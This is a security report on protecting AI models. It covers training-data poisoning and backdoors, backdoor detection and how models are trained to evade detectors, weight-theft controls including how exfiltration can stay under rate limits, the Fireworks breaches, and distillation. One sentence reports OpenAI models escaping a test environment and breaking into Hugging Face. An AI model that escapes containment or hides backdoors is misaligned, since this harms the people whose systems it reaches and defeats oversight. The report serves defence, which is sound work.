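*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model, as researchers used to assume. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

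Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, which was longer for the larger models. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

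The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same share of training text at every size, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to succeed on the largest model.

This result has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

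Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. It survived post-training and was stronger in larger models. With 32 attempts per prompt, one kind of trigger worked on more than 90% of test prompts in the largest model, and another kind worked on about 10%.

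However, those results used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents, the weaker kind of trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The team did not test the stronger kind with so few documents. So it is too early to say that 250 documents are enough to plant any backdoor an attacker might want.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would reach it. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. About 72% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13% chance, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments.

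Automated software could post that many. But the planted comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect. The estimate also comes from simulations with one public filtering system, and big developers may filter differently.

Graf and colleagues then poisoned models to favour one brand over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The effect faded more in larger models, which is the opposite of what Hu's team found. One possible explanation, which neither team tested, is that clean training can correct a general preference because it affects many ordinary answers, whereas clean training data never contains a secret trigger.

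### Private data

Insiders, such as an employee or contractor who labels the bank's letters, can change the labels directly, without relying on a web crawler to pick up poisoned data. Customers control only the letters they send, which can affect the model if the company retrains on them.

A company can't rely on a large number of clean examples to offset poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and kept the number of poisoned examples the same, the attack worked about as well as before.

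### What each control can detect

The main controls for training data deal with different stages of this attack. Some can only detect changes made after the company collected the data.

| Control | Tampering after collection | Poison already present at collection |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the collected files | Detects any change | Cannot detect it |
| Access limits and change logs | Reduce the number of people who can do it and help identify who did | Cannot detect it |
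| Checks on sources | Little help | Can exclude risky material |
| Filtering | Detects some of it, if repeated before training | Detects some of it |
| Held-out tests | Detect general damage, rarely a backdoor | Detect general damage, rarely a backdoor |

The company should hash each file on arrival and check the hashes before every training run. It needs to store the hashes where people who can edit the data cannot change them. It should also hash the settings that determine how much of each source goes into training, to catch an insider who changes the mixture.

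Hashes are less convenient for data that stays on other people's websites. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of 3.3 million images with the versions online in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still there, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images, though most are probably harmless, since many websites had probably just resized or re-encoded their pictures. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets have still added hashes. A company can avoid losing images this way by storing its own copy of the data.

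Legitimate corrections also change a hash, so the company needs a log of who made each change and why. The usual limits on access apply, and a second person can review changes to labels, which takes little time if changes are rare. If staff relabel hundreds of letters a day, checking a random sample is more realistic.

For web data, Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Waiting before using the data also helps. Holding a snapshot of English Wikipedia for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits that volunteers catch in time from 50% to 90%. The company could likewise wait a few weeks before training on new letters so staff have time to notice a strange batch, but the model would then be slower to learn about new kinds of letter.

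Filters have to catch almost every poisoned document when a few hundred are enough to poison a model. If an attacker gets 5,000 poisoned documents into a collection and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out.

The sorted letters that the company uses to check outside models can also serve as a held-out test, as long as it never trains on them. RAND advises checking the test data for tampering and watching the training loss (the model's error during training) for unusual movements. These measures should reveal poisoned data that makes the model worse in general, but they seldom reveal a backdoor. In Hu's experiments, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

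### Signing a model

Once training is finished, the company can protect the result with a signature. OpenSSF Model Signing is a standard way of doing this:

1. Calculate a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. Put the file names and hashes in a list and sign the list.
3. Publish the signature with the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.

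If someone changes a single weight, the fourth step fails. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, with a certificate or through Sigstore.

NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users still have to set up the signature check on their own servers. A company that deploys models should have its inference server refuse any model that fails the check.

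The signature should cover the whole release folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. This leaves out the template, which arranges the user's text before the model receives it, so an attacker can edit the template to change the model's behaviour while the signature stays valid. Signing and checking the complete release prevents this attack.

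### Bills of materials and model cards

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as the base model, datasets and software. A publisher can supply one to show users what went into the model, which a valid signature doesn't show. CycloneDX, a format from the security non-profit OWASP, covers models and datasets and is now an international standard, ECMA-424, as *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, is the main alternative and has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0.

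These lists, like an inventory of software packages, are most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with complete records can look up every model that used it.

Model cards and datasheets are written for people to read. A model card describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, and a datasheet does something similar for a dataset. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Publishers may have improved since then, but the standards generally leave out security. Appel proposes adding a security section, but this would take more of the developers' time, and the effort is already one reason they skip documentation.

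### Tracing one model back

Suppose the company finds that its letter-sorting model misfiles certain letters and wants to know why. It would work backwards through these records:

| Link in the chain | What the record should contain | Where it often breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the server | Hash and signature | Someone compressed the weights after signing, so the hash no longer matches |
| Fine-tuning run | Code version, packages, settings, and hashes of the data and starting weights | An engineer ran it by hand and saved only the result |
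| Bank's letters | Dataset version, labellers and change log | Someone corrected the labels in place, overwriting the old version |
| Base model | Publisher, exact revision and hash | The publisher adapted it from another model and gave only that model's name |
| Base model's data | Sources, collection dates and filters | The publisher never released this information |

The company can repair the first three links itself. Each time it fine-tunes or compresses a model, it needs to sign the new file and record which file it came from. The company has far less influence over the last two links, and attempts to trace a model's origins most often stop at the base model's data.

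Even when a publisher fully describes its training data, users have to trust the description. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), current methods cannot efficiently create a cryptographic link between a signed record of training data and the model trained on it. A user can check that a dataset and a model are each genuine, but cannot easily check that the model was trained on that dataset.

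Even complete records and a valid signature don't rule out a backdoor, because a publisher could sign a model without knowing that it was trained on poisoned web pages. The company would have to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

### How well can anyone find a backdoor?

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years studying how to detect trojans, which are hidden bad behaviours that certain inputs set off in a model, in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models when the investigator has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but needs much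 more computation.

Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. Models also learn harmful shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, so a scanner can find a working trigger that nobody planted.

Some newer results are better, at least for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a scanner that tries to get a model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring phrases. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

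If the company put the chance that its base model contained such a backdoor at 1%, a clean scan would reduce that to about 0.12%. The scan would be less reassuring about other kinds of backdoor. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

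Adapters, the small sets of extra weights that some fine-tuning methods produce, seem easier to check. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a detector called PEFTGuard was nearly perfect on a collection of 13,300 adapters. It was trained on examples of good and bad adapters, so an attacker with a new method might evade it more easily.

Attackers can also train a model to hide its backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that examine activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. These detectors did well on a simple trigger, but all of them did worse on a model trained to evade them. The paper's own method, which doesn't use activations, still worked perfectly. That is promising, but nobody had yet designed an attack specifically against it.

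The company can screen both the model and the letters it receives. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a tool for screening prompts to models with adapters. The tool rejected 98.5% of prompts containing a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. At those rates, if the bank receives 1,000 ordinary letters a day, the tool would hold back about 34 for a person to read, which is probably manageable. A persistent attacker could still get a letter past it.

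If the company finds a backdoor, it should usually go back to an earlier clean version and retrain. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because some of the bad behaviour may remain after a repair. The company can retrain safely only if its records show which version came before the poisoning.

Since a backdoor could survive all these checks, the company should also limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because this works whatever the trigger is. The letter-sorting model needs to do little more than choose a topic from a fixed list and draft a reply for an employee to approve. A trigger could still make the model misfile a letter, so someone should regularly read a random sample of the letters marked as needing no reply.

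## Keeping model weights from being stolen

A developer can trace every part of its model and still lose the weights to someone who copies the file. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models among the most capable of their time. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download it. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral blamed the leak of one of its models on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, because someone who already had the file passed it on. The cheapest controls govern who holds a copy, and a developer should have them in place before it buys special hardware.

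### Fewer copies, people and programs

Copies of the weights pile up quickly. A training run saves them at intervals, engineers duplicate them to test a change, and another team makes a compressed version that needs less computing power to run. Backups duplicate all of these. The developer has to list every copy, delete those that nobody needs, and move the rest to a few servers that log each access.

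No copy of the weights should be on a laptop, which leaves the building and connects to networks the company doesn't control. Personal computers are worse still. RAND describes how attackers got into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, through a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed the update.

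The number of people with access matters as much as the number of copies. Suppose each person who can read the weights has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them, selling them or losing a password to someone who will. The chance that at least one person does so within a year is 63% if 1,000 people have access and 2% if 20 do.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access to them falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Restricted interfaces, which RAND expects from SL3 upward, make it easier to limit access. A researcher who wants to compare two versions of a model can send both the same questions and read the answers without opening the weight files. Someone who studies a model's internal workings needs more than its answers, but an interface could supply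 the intermediate numbers for a few layers at a time and cap the total amount released.

Programs need the same scrutiny, because backup software and job schedulers often have permission to read everything, and an intruder who takes over one of them doesn't have to impersonate an employee. RAND's experts also worried about "break glass" access, which lets someone in operations or the legal department reach every encryption key in an emergency or to answer a legal demand. This access bypasses most other defences, and some of the people who hold it know little about technology.

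### Two approvals and an encryption key

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger safeguards under its ASL-3 standard. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. Anthropic also tightened its procedure for changing systems and allowed only approved programs to run on staff computers, which makes it harder for an attacker with a stolen laptop account to install tools.

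Even when access requires two people's approval, the number of people who can approve it still needs to be reduced. In the example above, with 1,000 people who each have a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that two or more are compromised that year is still 26%. With 20 people, it is about 0.02%. These figures overstate the danger from dishonest employees, who would have to find each other, but not the danger from a thief who collects passwords. They also assume that each person is compromised independently, but the LiteLLM attack showed how one stolen token can lead to both approvers' accounts.

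Encryption makes stored weights unreadable without a key, so a stolen disk or forgotten backup is useless to a thief if the key is stored elsewhere. The developer can keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses them without revealing them, and require two approvals for each new use of a key.

RAND's SL5 benchmark goes further and forbids any alternative way of recovering a key. This removes emergency ("break glass") access, but a developer that loses the key also loses the copy of the model encrypted with it. No key policy protects the weights from an intruder on an ordinary inference server, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model.

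### Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who reaches decrypted weights still has to get them out. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing this by the connection speed gives the minimum time needed to copy the model. The table also includes a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, of the kind that the company with the bank's letters might fine-tune.

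| Outgoing limit | One-terabyte model | 16-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 21 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 36 hours |

At the highest transfer speed, the theft finishes before anyone can read an alert. At the lowest, a security team has three months to notice that a large model is being copied out. Even the lowest speed does little to protect the small model, so its owner should rely more on controlling access.

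The limit helps only if it is far below the normal traffic of a large service. Suppose a service usually sends out 1 gigabit a second and its operator sets a limit of 2 gigabits to allow for busy hours. A thief can use the spare gigabit to copy the terabyte in a little over two hours without slowing the service for customers. If an alarm goes off whenever traffic rises by more than 10%, the thief can stay just under that and finish in about 22 hours.

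A limit of 1 megabit a second would be much safer, but it is too low for a busy service. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so 1 megabit a second carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second, ignoring network overhead. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is enough for about 600 users at a time. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users needs a gigabit a second for its text alone. A one-megabyte image would take up the whole 1-megabit connection for eight seconds.

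The developer can reduce the conflict by setting different limits for different machines. Storage servers and research clusters seldom need to send much to the outside, so their limit can be very low. Inference servers need a higher one, but the developer can restrict them to sending answers and route logs, updates and website images through machines that hold no weights. It can also cap each server separately. But if many servers hold the same model, an intruder who controls 100 of them can take a different hundredth of the file from each. At 1 megabit a second per server, this cuts the time needed to steal the file from 93 days to 22 hours, so the developer also has to watch the total sent by all servers.

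RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Based on the arithmetic, each side may be right about different machines, because a strict limit disrupts legitimate work far less on a storage server than on a public chatbot.

A thief can also halve the time by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which usually leaves a model that still works well. A patient thief can stay under any limit for months if nobody notices. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so RAND adds a ban on personal devices near the weights at SL4.

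Anthropic called its egress limits preliminary in May 2025, and in February 2026 it was still enforcing them in the network, although SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. An intruder who gains control of the network equipment may be able to change its settings, whereas a device built to pass a fixed maximum number of bits per second has no such setting.

### Hiding the weights from the machine's operator

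A trusted execution environment deals with the gap that ordinary encryption leaves, which is that the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Processor makers have offered these environments for years, and Nvidia has extended the idea to the graphics processors that run large models. The industry calls it confidential computing. Loading a model works roughly like this:

1. The processor and the graphics chip each contain a secret key from the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
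2. When the protected environment starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software inside it.
3. The hardware signs a report containing that fingerprint. This step is called attestation.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are right, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the environment.
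5. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model. Outside it, the weights exist only in encrypted form, including on the connection between the two chips.

An administrator with full control of the server's operating system should then be unable to read the weights. This is especially useful to a developer running its model on rented machines. But the hardware only confirms which software is running, and approved software can have flaws. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the environment will not stop it from doing so. The developer therefore has to keep that program small enough to review properly, and guard the list of approved fingerprints as carefully as the keys.

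RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND included it in the SL4 benchmark with the qualification "when available".

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that showed how much the protection depends on physical security. They placed inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The same data at the same memory address always produced the same encrypted result, and they used these repetitions to recover secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false report, and a key server that trusts it will send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics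 chips, which rely on the processor beside them.

The chip makers said their products don't promise to stop attacks of this kind, which require physical access to the machine. That is a reasonable limit to state, but it leaves a gap for anyone who bought the product because they didn't trust the operator of the building. The environment is still useful against intruders who work over the internet, since they can't attach equipment to the memory, but a cloud company's technician can, as can a state that recruits one.

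A developer can narrow the gap by having its key server accept reports only from particular chips in buildings it has inspected. A key extracted from another machine would then not be enough. The draft SL5 standard proposes AI chips whose security doesn't depend on the computer around them. Until such chips exist, the security of the encryption still depends partly on guards and locked cabinets.

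### Insiders and personnel checks

In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he copied confidential material into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. They also said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, so the entry records showed him at work.

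Ding took know-how, not weights, so most of the controls on weights would have done little to stop him. Even at 1 megabit a second, someone can copy out 100 megabytes of documents in 13 minutes, about the time it takes to copy out the terabyte of weights at full speed. Google had to let Ding read much of this material because he needed it for his job. It had a better chance of catching him by noticing the uploads and by comparing badge records with where his laptop and phone connected.

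Authorities charged an OpenAI engineer in another insider case in October 2026. The charges are unproven, so they are not yet reliable evidence of how such thefts happen.

Personnel checks begin with references and a criminal record search before hiring. These reveal little about whether an employee will later fall into debt or be blackmailed. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore includes an advanced insider threat programme and occasional integrity tests, in which the company might offer an employee a staged chance to break the rules. It also includes vetting investors and others with influence over the company. SL5 adds personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material, since a state can threaten people as well as bribe them.

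Investigating employees' character and finances can damage the trust that research depends on. RAND found that its experts disagreed most about SL4 and SL5 measures that harmed productivity, collaboration and culture. A company can reduce the harm by starting with controls on access. If no single person can copy the weights, the company has less reason to investigate everybody's finances. It should also remove people's access on the day they resign or change jobs, which costs little and is unlikely to offend anyone.

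### What SL4 and SL5 add, and what Anthropic reports

The next table sets out the main additions that RAND's two highest levels make to these controls.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Isolated storage with few means of communication | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Output | Limits on the output rate that hardware enforces | Strict limits on every connection to the isolated network |
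| Weights in use | Trusted execution environments, when available | Mathematical verification of key hardware, and noise or delays that hide clues in its timing |
| Building | More guards than SL3, a log of every access, no personal devices nearby | Supervision of everyone who enters, routine inspection of devices |
| Staff | Advanced insider programme and integrity tests | Personal protection for people at risk |
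| Testing | Automated and manual attempts to steal the weights | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

A production model is the hardest case at SL5, because customers have to be able to use it over the internet while its weights stay out of reach. RAND recommends developing something like a hardware security module for machine learning, which would hold the weights and allow only the functions needed to run the model. No such product was available when RAND wrote its report.

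Anthropic set a lower target for its May 2025 controls, which it designed mainly against sophisticated attackers without state backing. This is close to the aim of SL3, though Anthropic uses its own scale. Under the policy behind that scale, the company has to move to a stricter standard of safeguards when a model reaches a set capability threshold. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic reserved the right to switch the measures off if a model turned out not to need them.

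This policy avoids the cost of protecting a weak model as if it were a dangerous one. But some measures for the higher levels take years to put in place, so the policy works only if the company can predict well in advance when its model will cross a threshold.

Anthropic has described individual security controls, so outsiders know something about its defences. They can learn less about its competitors' defences from those companies' general claims about their level of security.

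### The Fireworks breaches

Many companies keep their models and data on another firm's machines and depend on that firm's security controls. Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026, each by a different route.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said the intruder had reached settings used in evaluation jobs for a limited number of customers (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). These settings contained keys and tokens that the customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks had no evidence that anyone had reached models, datasets or customers' requests. It has not said how the intruder got the credentials.

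The other route went through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, the intruder used the provider "to reach Fireworks development machines" and ran an unauthorized job there, which exposed more customer data, according to the company's notice, quoted in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

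Fireworks published a more detailed statement on 9 November, after bringing in investigators from Palo Alto Networks. It said the intruder had accessed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal, links this access to the early October breach. It also cites a single unnamed source as saying that the later breach involved tens of thousands of files.

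"Incomplete" could mean that the thieves got only part of each file, which would be hard to use, or that the models were still in training, in which case they may already work. Either way, a customer who relied on the October bulletin would have replaced its keys but had no reason to treat its datasets or models as exposed.

Fireworks linked the activity to criminals who resell stolen access to language models, which is known as LLMjacking. Google's incident responders, quoted by Greig, have seen individual victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. The group may therefore have wanted keys more than weights. Even if nobody would target a small company's model, that is little protection when the model is stored alongside thousands of others, because a thief who came for something else can take it too.

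Three of the customers have described what happened to them, but David notes that their statements don't confirm that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

- **Uber** had built a cloud storage area for Fireworks. On 7 October, an attacker used the provider's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there, and Uber's alerts did not go off. Uber cut the connection on 9 October, the day it was told. The Russian business outlet Инк puts the number of drivers notified at nearly 150,000.
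- **Cursor**, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other credentials that nobody had removed. An attacker used them to publish a tampered Claude Code extension, which Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours on 29 October.
- **Notion**, which makes software for shared documents, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Most of the transcripts could not be traced to anyone.

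The transcripts Notion lost may have been stored as data for jobs that classified how its customers used AI, which it also used Fireworks to run. That would be consistent with Fireworks' statement that it had no evidence that prompts or answers leaked from its inference service. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the inference service keeps no customer data by default. A promise to retain no data covers only the services it names, so customers need to ask what the provider's other services keep.

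After the breaches, Fireworks revoked credentials, narrowed the routes between its networks and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves. Most of these measures are among the early, inexpensive controls described above.

Hosting companies have also had trouble keeping customers' models and data separate. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, broke out of their containers, and reached other customers' models and data. All three providers fixed the flaws. The researchers concluded that containers alone don't isolate customers well enough.

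The company with the bank's letters can't inspect its provider's whole network, but it can decide what the provider holds. David recommends restricting every key given to a supplier, sending as little data as possible and practising how to cut the supplier off. The company could issue a key that opens one folder and expires when the job ends, and remove the account numbers from the letters before sending them. It can also make the key work only from the provider's network addresses. That would stop a thief from using a copied key elsewhere, but not from inside the provider's network.

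### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes a security problem when a developer distills a rival's model against the rival's terms.

Someone who steals the weights has the original model and can run it without the owner's filters or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Distillation, which trains another model on the original's answers, produces an imitation that may match the original on the kinds of question used in training and do much worse on others. It also requires a base model and the computing power to train it. But it doesn't require a break-in, and controls on copying the weights file won't prevent it.

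Distillation is hard to block. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $100,000, compared with a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. The text would fill about 40 gigabytes and leave through the same connection that delivers answers to every customer. If the rival spread the requests over 20,000 accounts and 50 days, each account would request ten answers a day, fewer than many ordinary customers do.

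A cap on each account would therefore miss this rival, though it would stop a careless one. The developer is more likely to catch this rival by looking across accounts for shared payment details, similar questions or simultaneous activity. Checking customers' identities makes it more expensive to open thousands of false accounts, but it also delays honest customers and drives some away.

The developer can also reveal less in each answer. An imitator learns more from each question if the interface shows the probability the model gave to each possible word, and few customers need those probabilities. The same is true of the model's full reasoning, which the developer can replace with a summary. However, some customers use the full reasoning to check answers, and a summary makes that harder.

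RAND lists a few countermeasures to imitation. At SL4, a system checks its outputs for signs of an attack, and at SL5 it always takes the same time to answer, so that attackers can't learn about the model from delays. RAND also points out that ordinary break-ins can help someone imitate a model, since an attacker with an employee's stolen credentials could reset the counters that limit how many questions a customer may ask. The experts were unsure how well many AI-specific defences work, and RAND left out several for which there was little evidence.

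US agencies issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026, so the government now treats it as a security matter as well as a commercial one. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but the rival behind them can open new ones or turn to another company's model. Developers that share the signs of a distillation campaign can recognise it sooner, although each would have to tell competitors something about its customers.

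## Hardening training clusters, inference servers and test environments

A developer can guard its weights file and still lose control of the machines that use it. A training cluster is a group of computers, usually with graphics processors, that share the work of training models. Someone who can run a program there may be able to read data and weights, collect credentials or use the processors for other work. Test environments, where engineers try out models and code they don't yet trust, carry the same risks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

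The company with the bank's letters rents only a few machines, but it probably runs most of the software in this table.

| Software | What it does | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Decides which machine runs which job | The ability to run a program on every machine |
| Containers | Pack each job with the software it needs and keep it apart from other jobs | A position from which to attack other jobs on the same machine |
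| GPU drivers and tools | Let jobs use the graphics processors | Control of the machine, because parts of this software run with high privileges |
| Experiment tracker | Records the settings and results of each training run | Research know-how, and sometimes the models themselves |
| Notebook | Lets a researcher write and run code in a web browser | Everything the researcher can access |
| Inference server | Loads a model and answers requests | The weights and the customers' requests |
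| Gateway | Passes requests to models from different providers | Keys to all those providers |

### Software built for trusted networks

Machine learning grew out of academic and data science projects, as Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (2026) points out, and for years people ran its tools among colleagues they trusted. Letting anyone start a job without a password is convenient in a lab of ten people, but on a rented machine with a public address, the same setting lets anyone on the internet start one.

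The standard installations also contain many packages that a training job doesn't need. In January 2026, Chainguard counted 269 packages and 161 known vulnerabilities in a nightly test image of PyTorch, compared with 132 packages and three vulnerabilities in its own version. Chainguard sells these smaller images, and attackers may have no way to reach many of the 161 flaws. But a company loses little by removing packages it doesn't use, and it then has fewer to patch.

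### A job scheduler with no login

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Its job interface runs any program it receives, without requiring a login. Ray's maintainers say they intended this because Ray belongs on a private network. They write in the documentation that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." They dispute that the missing login is a vulnerability, and by November 2025 they had not patched it directly, so users had no safe version to upgrade to.

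The security firm Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers were using the interface to mine cryptocurrency and steal data, and called the problem ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by a different group. These attackers limited their processor use to about 60% so that nobody would notice a slowdown. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while 23.9 gigabytes of their memory were in use. An operator therefore needs to compare the scheduler's list of jobs with readings from the GPUs.

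Oligo found a few thousand exposed Ray servers in its original research and more than 200,000 in November 2025. The later count includes decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised. Still, the number grew after the problem became public, so a warning in the documentation has evidently not kept people from putting Ray on the internet.

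The maintainers have a point, since a job scheduler is meant to run other people's code, and a login would not stop a malicious user who has an account. But it would have kept out the attackers, who were strangers. Operators can get the same protection by putting Ray on a private network, requiring a login to enter that network, and checking that Ray can't be reached from outside. They can't rely on others to shut the attackers down. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November, and by 10 November the group was distributing its malware through GitHub.

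### A flaw copied between inference servers

A large model may not fit on one GPU, so an inference server often divides the work among processes that send each other messages. Several popular servers sent these messages with the ZeroMQ library and unpacked them with pickle. Unpacking a pickle can run code, so any outsider who could reach the connection might be able to take over the server.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces the flaw through servers from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Developers had spread it by copying files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. After Oligo told Meta about it in September 2024, Meta replaced pickle with JSON, which holds no instructions, but the copies in other projects were still vulnerable. According to the technology journalist Sharma, vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server later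 fixed theirs. In November 2025, Cyber Security News listed SGLang's fix as incomplete.

An inventory of packages would not have revealed that these projects shared code, because it lists each package by name and not the files its developers copied from elsewhere. A company that read about Meta's flaw in 2024 could have searched its own inference server's source code for the same use of pickle, but few companies have the staff for that. Keeping the message connections private protects a server even if nobody has found the flaw yet. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some belonging to inference clusters.

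### A way out of the container

Containers on one machine share its operating system, while each virtual machine has its own. Containers therefore start quickly but provide weaker isolation between customers' jobs. A container also relies on software outside it to use a GPU, and many cloud services use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for this.

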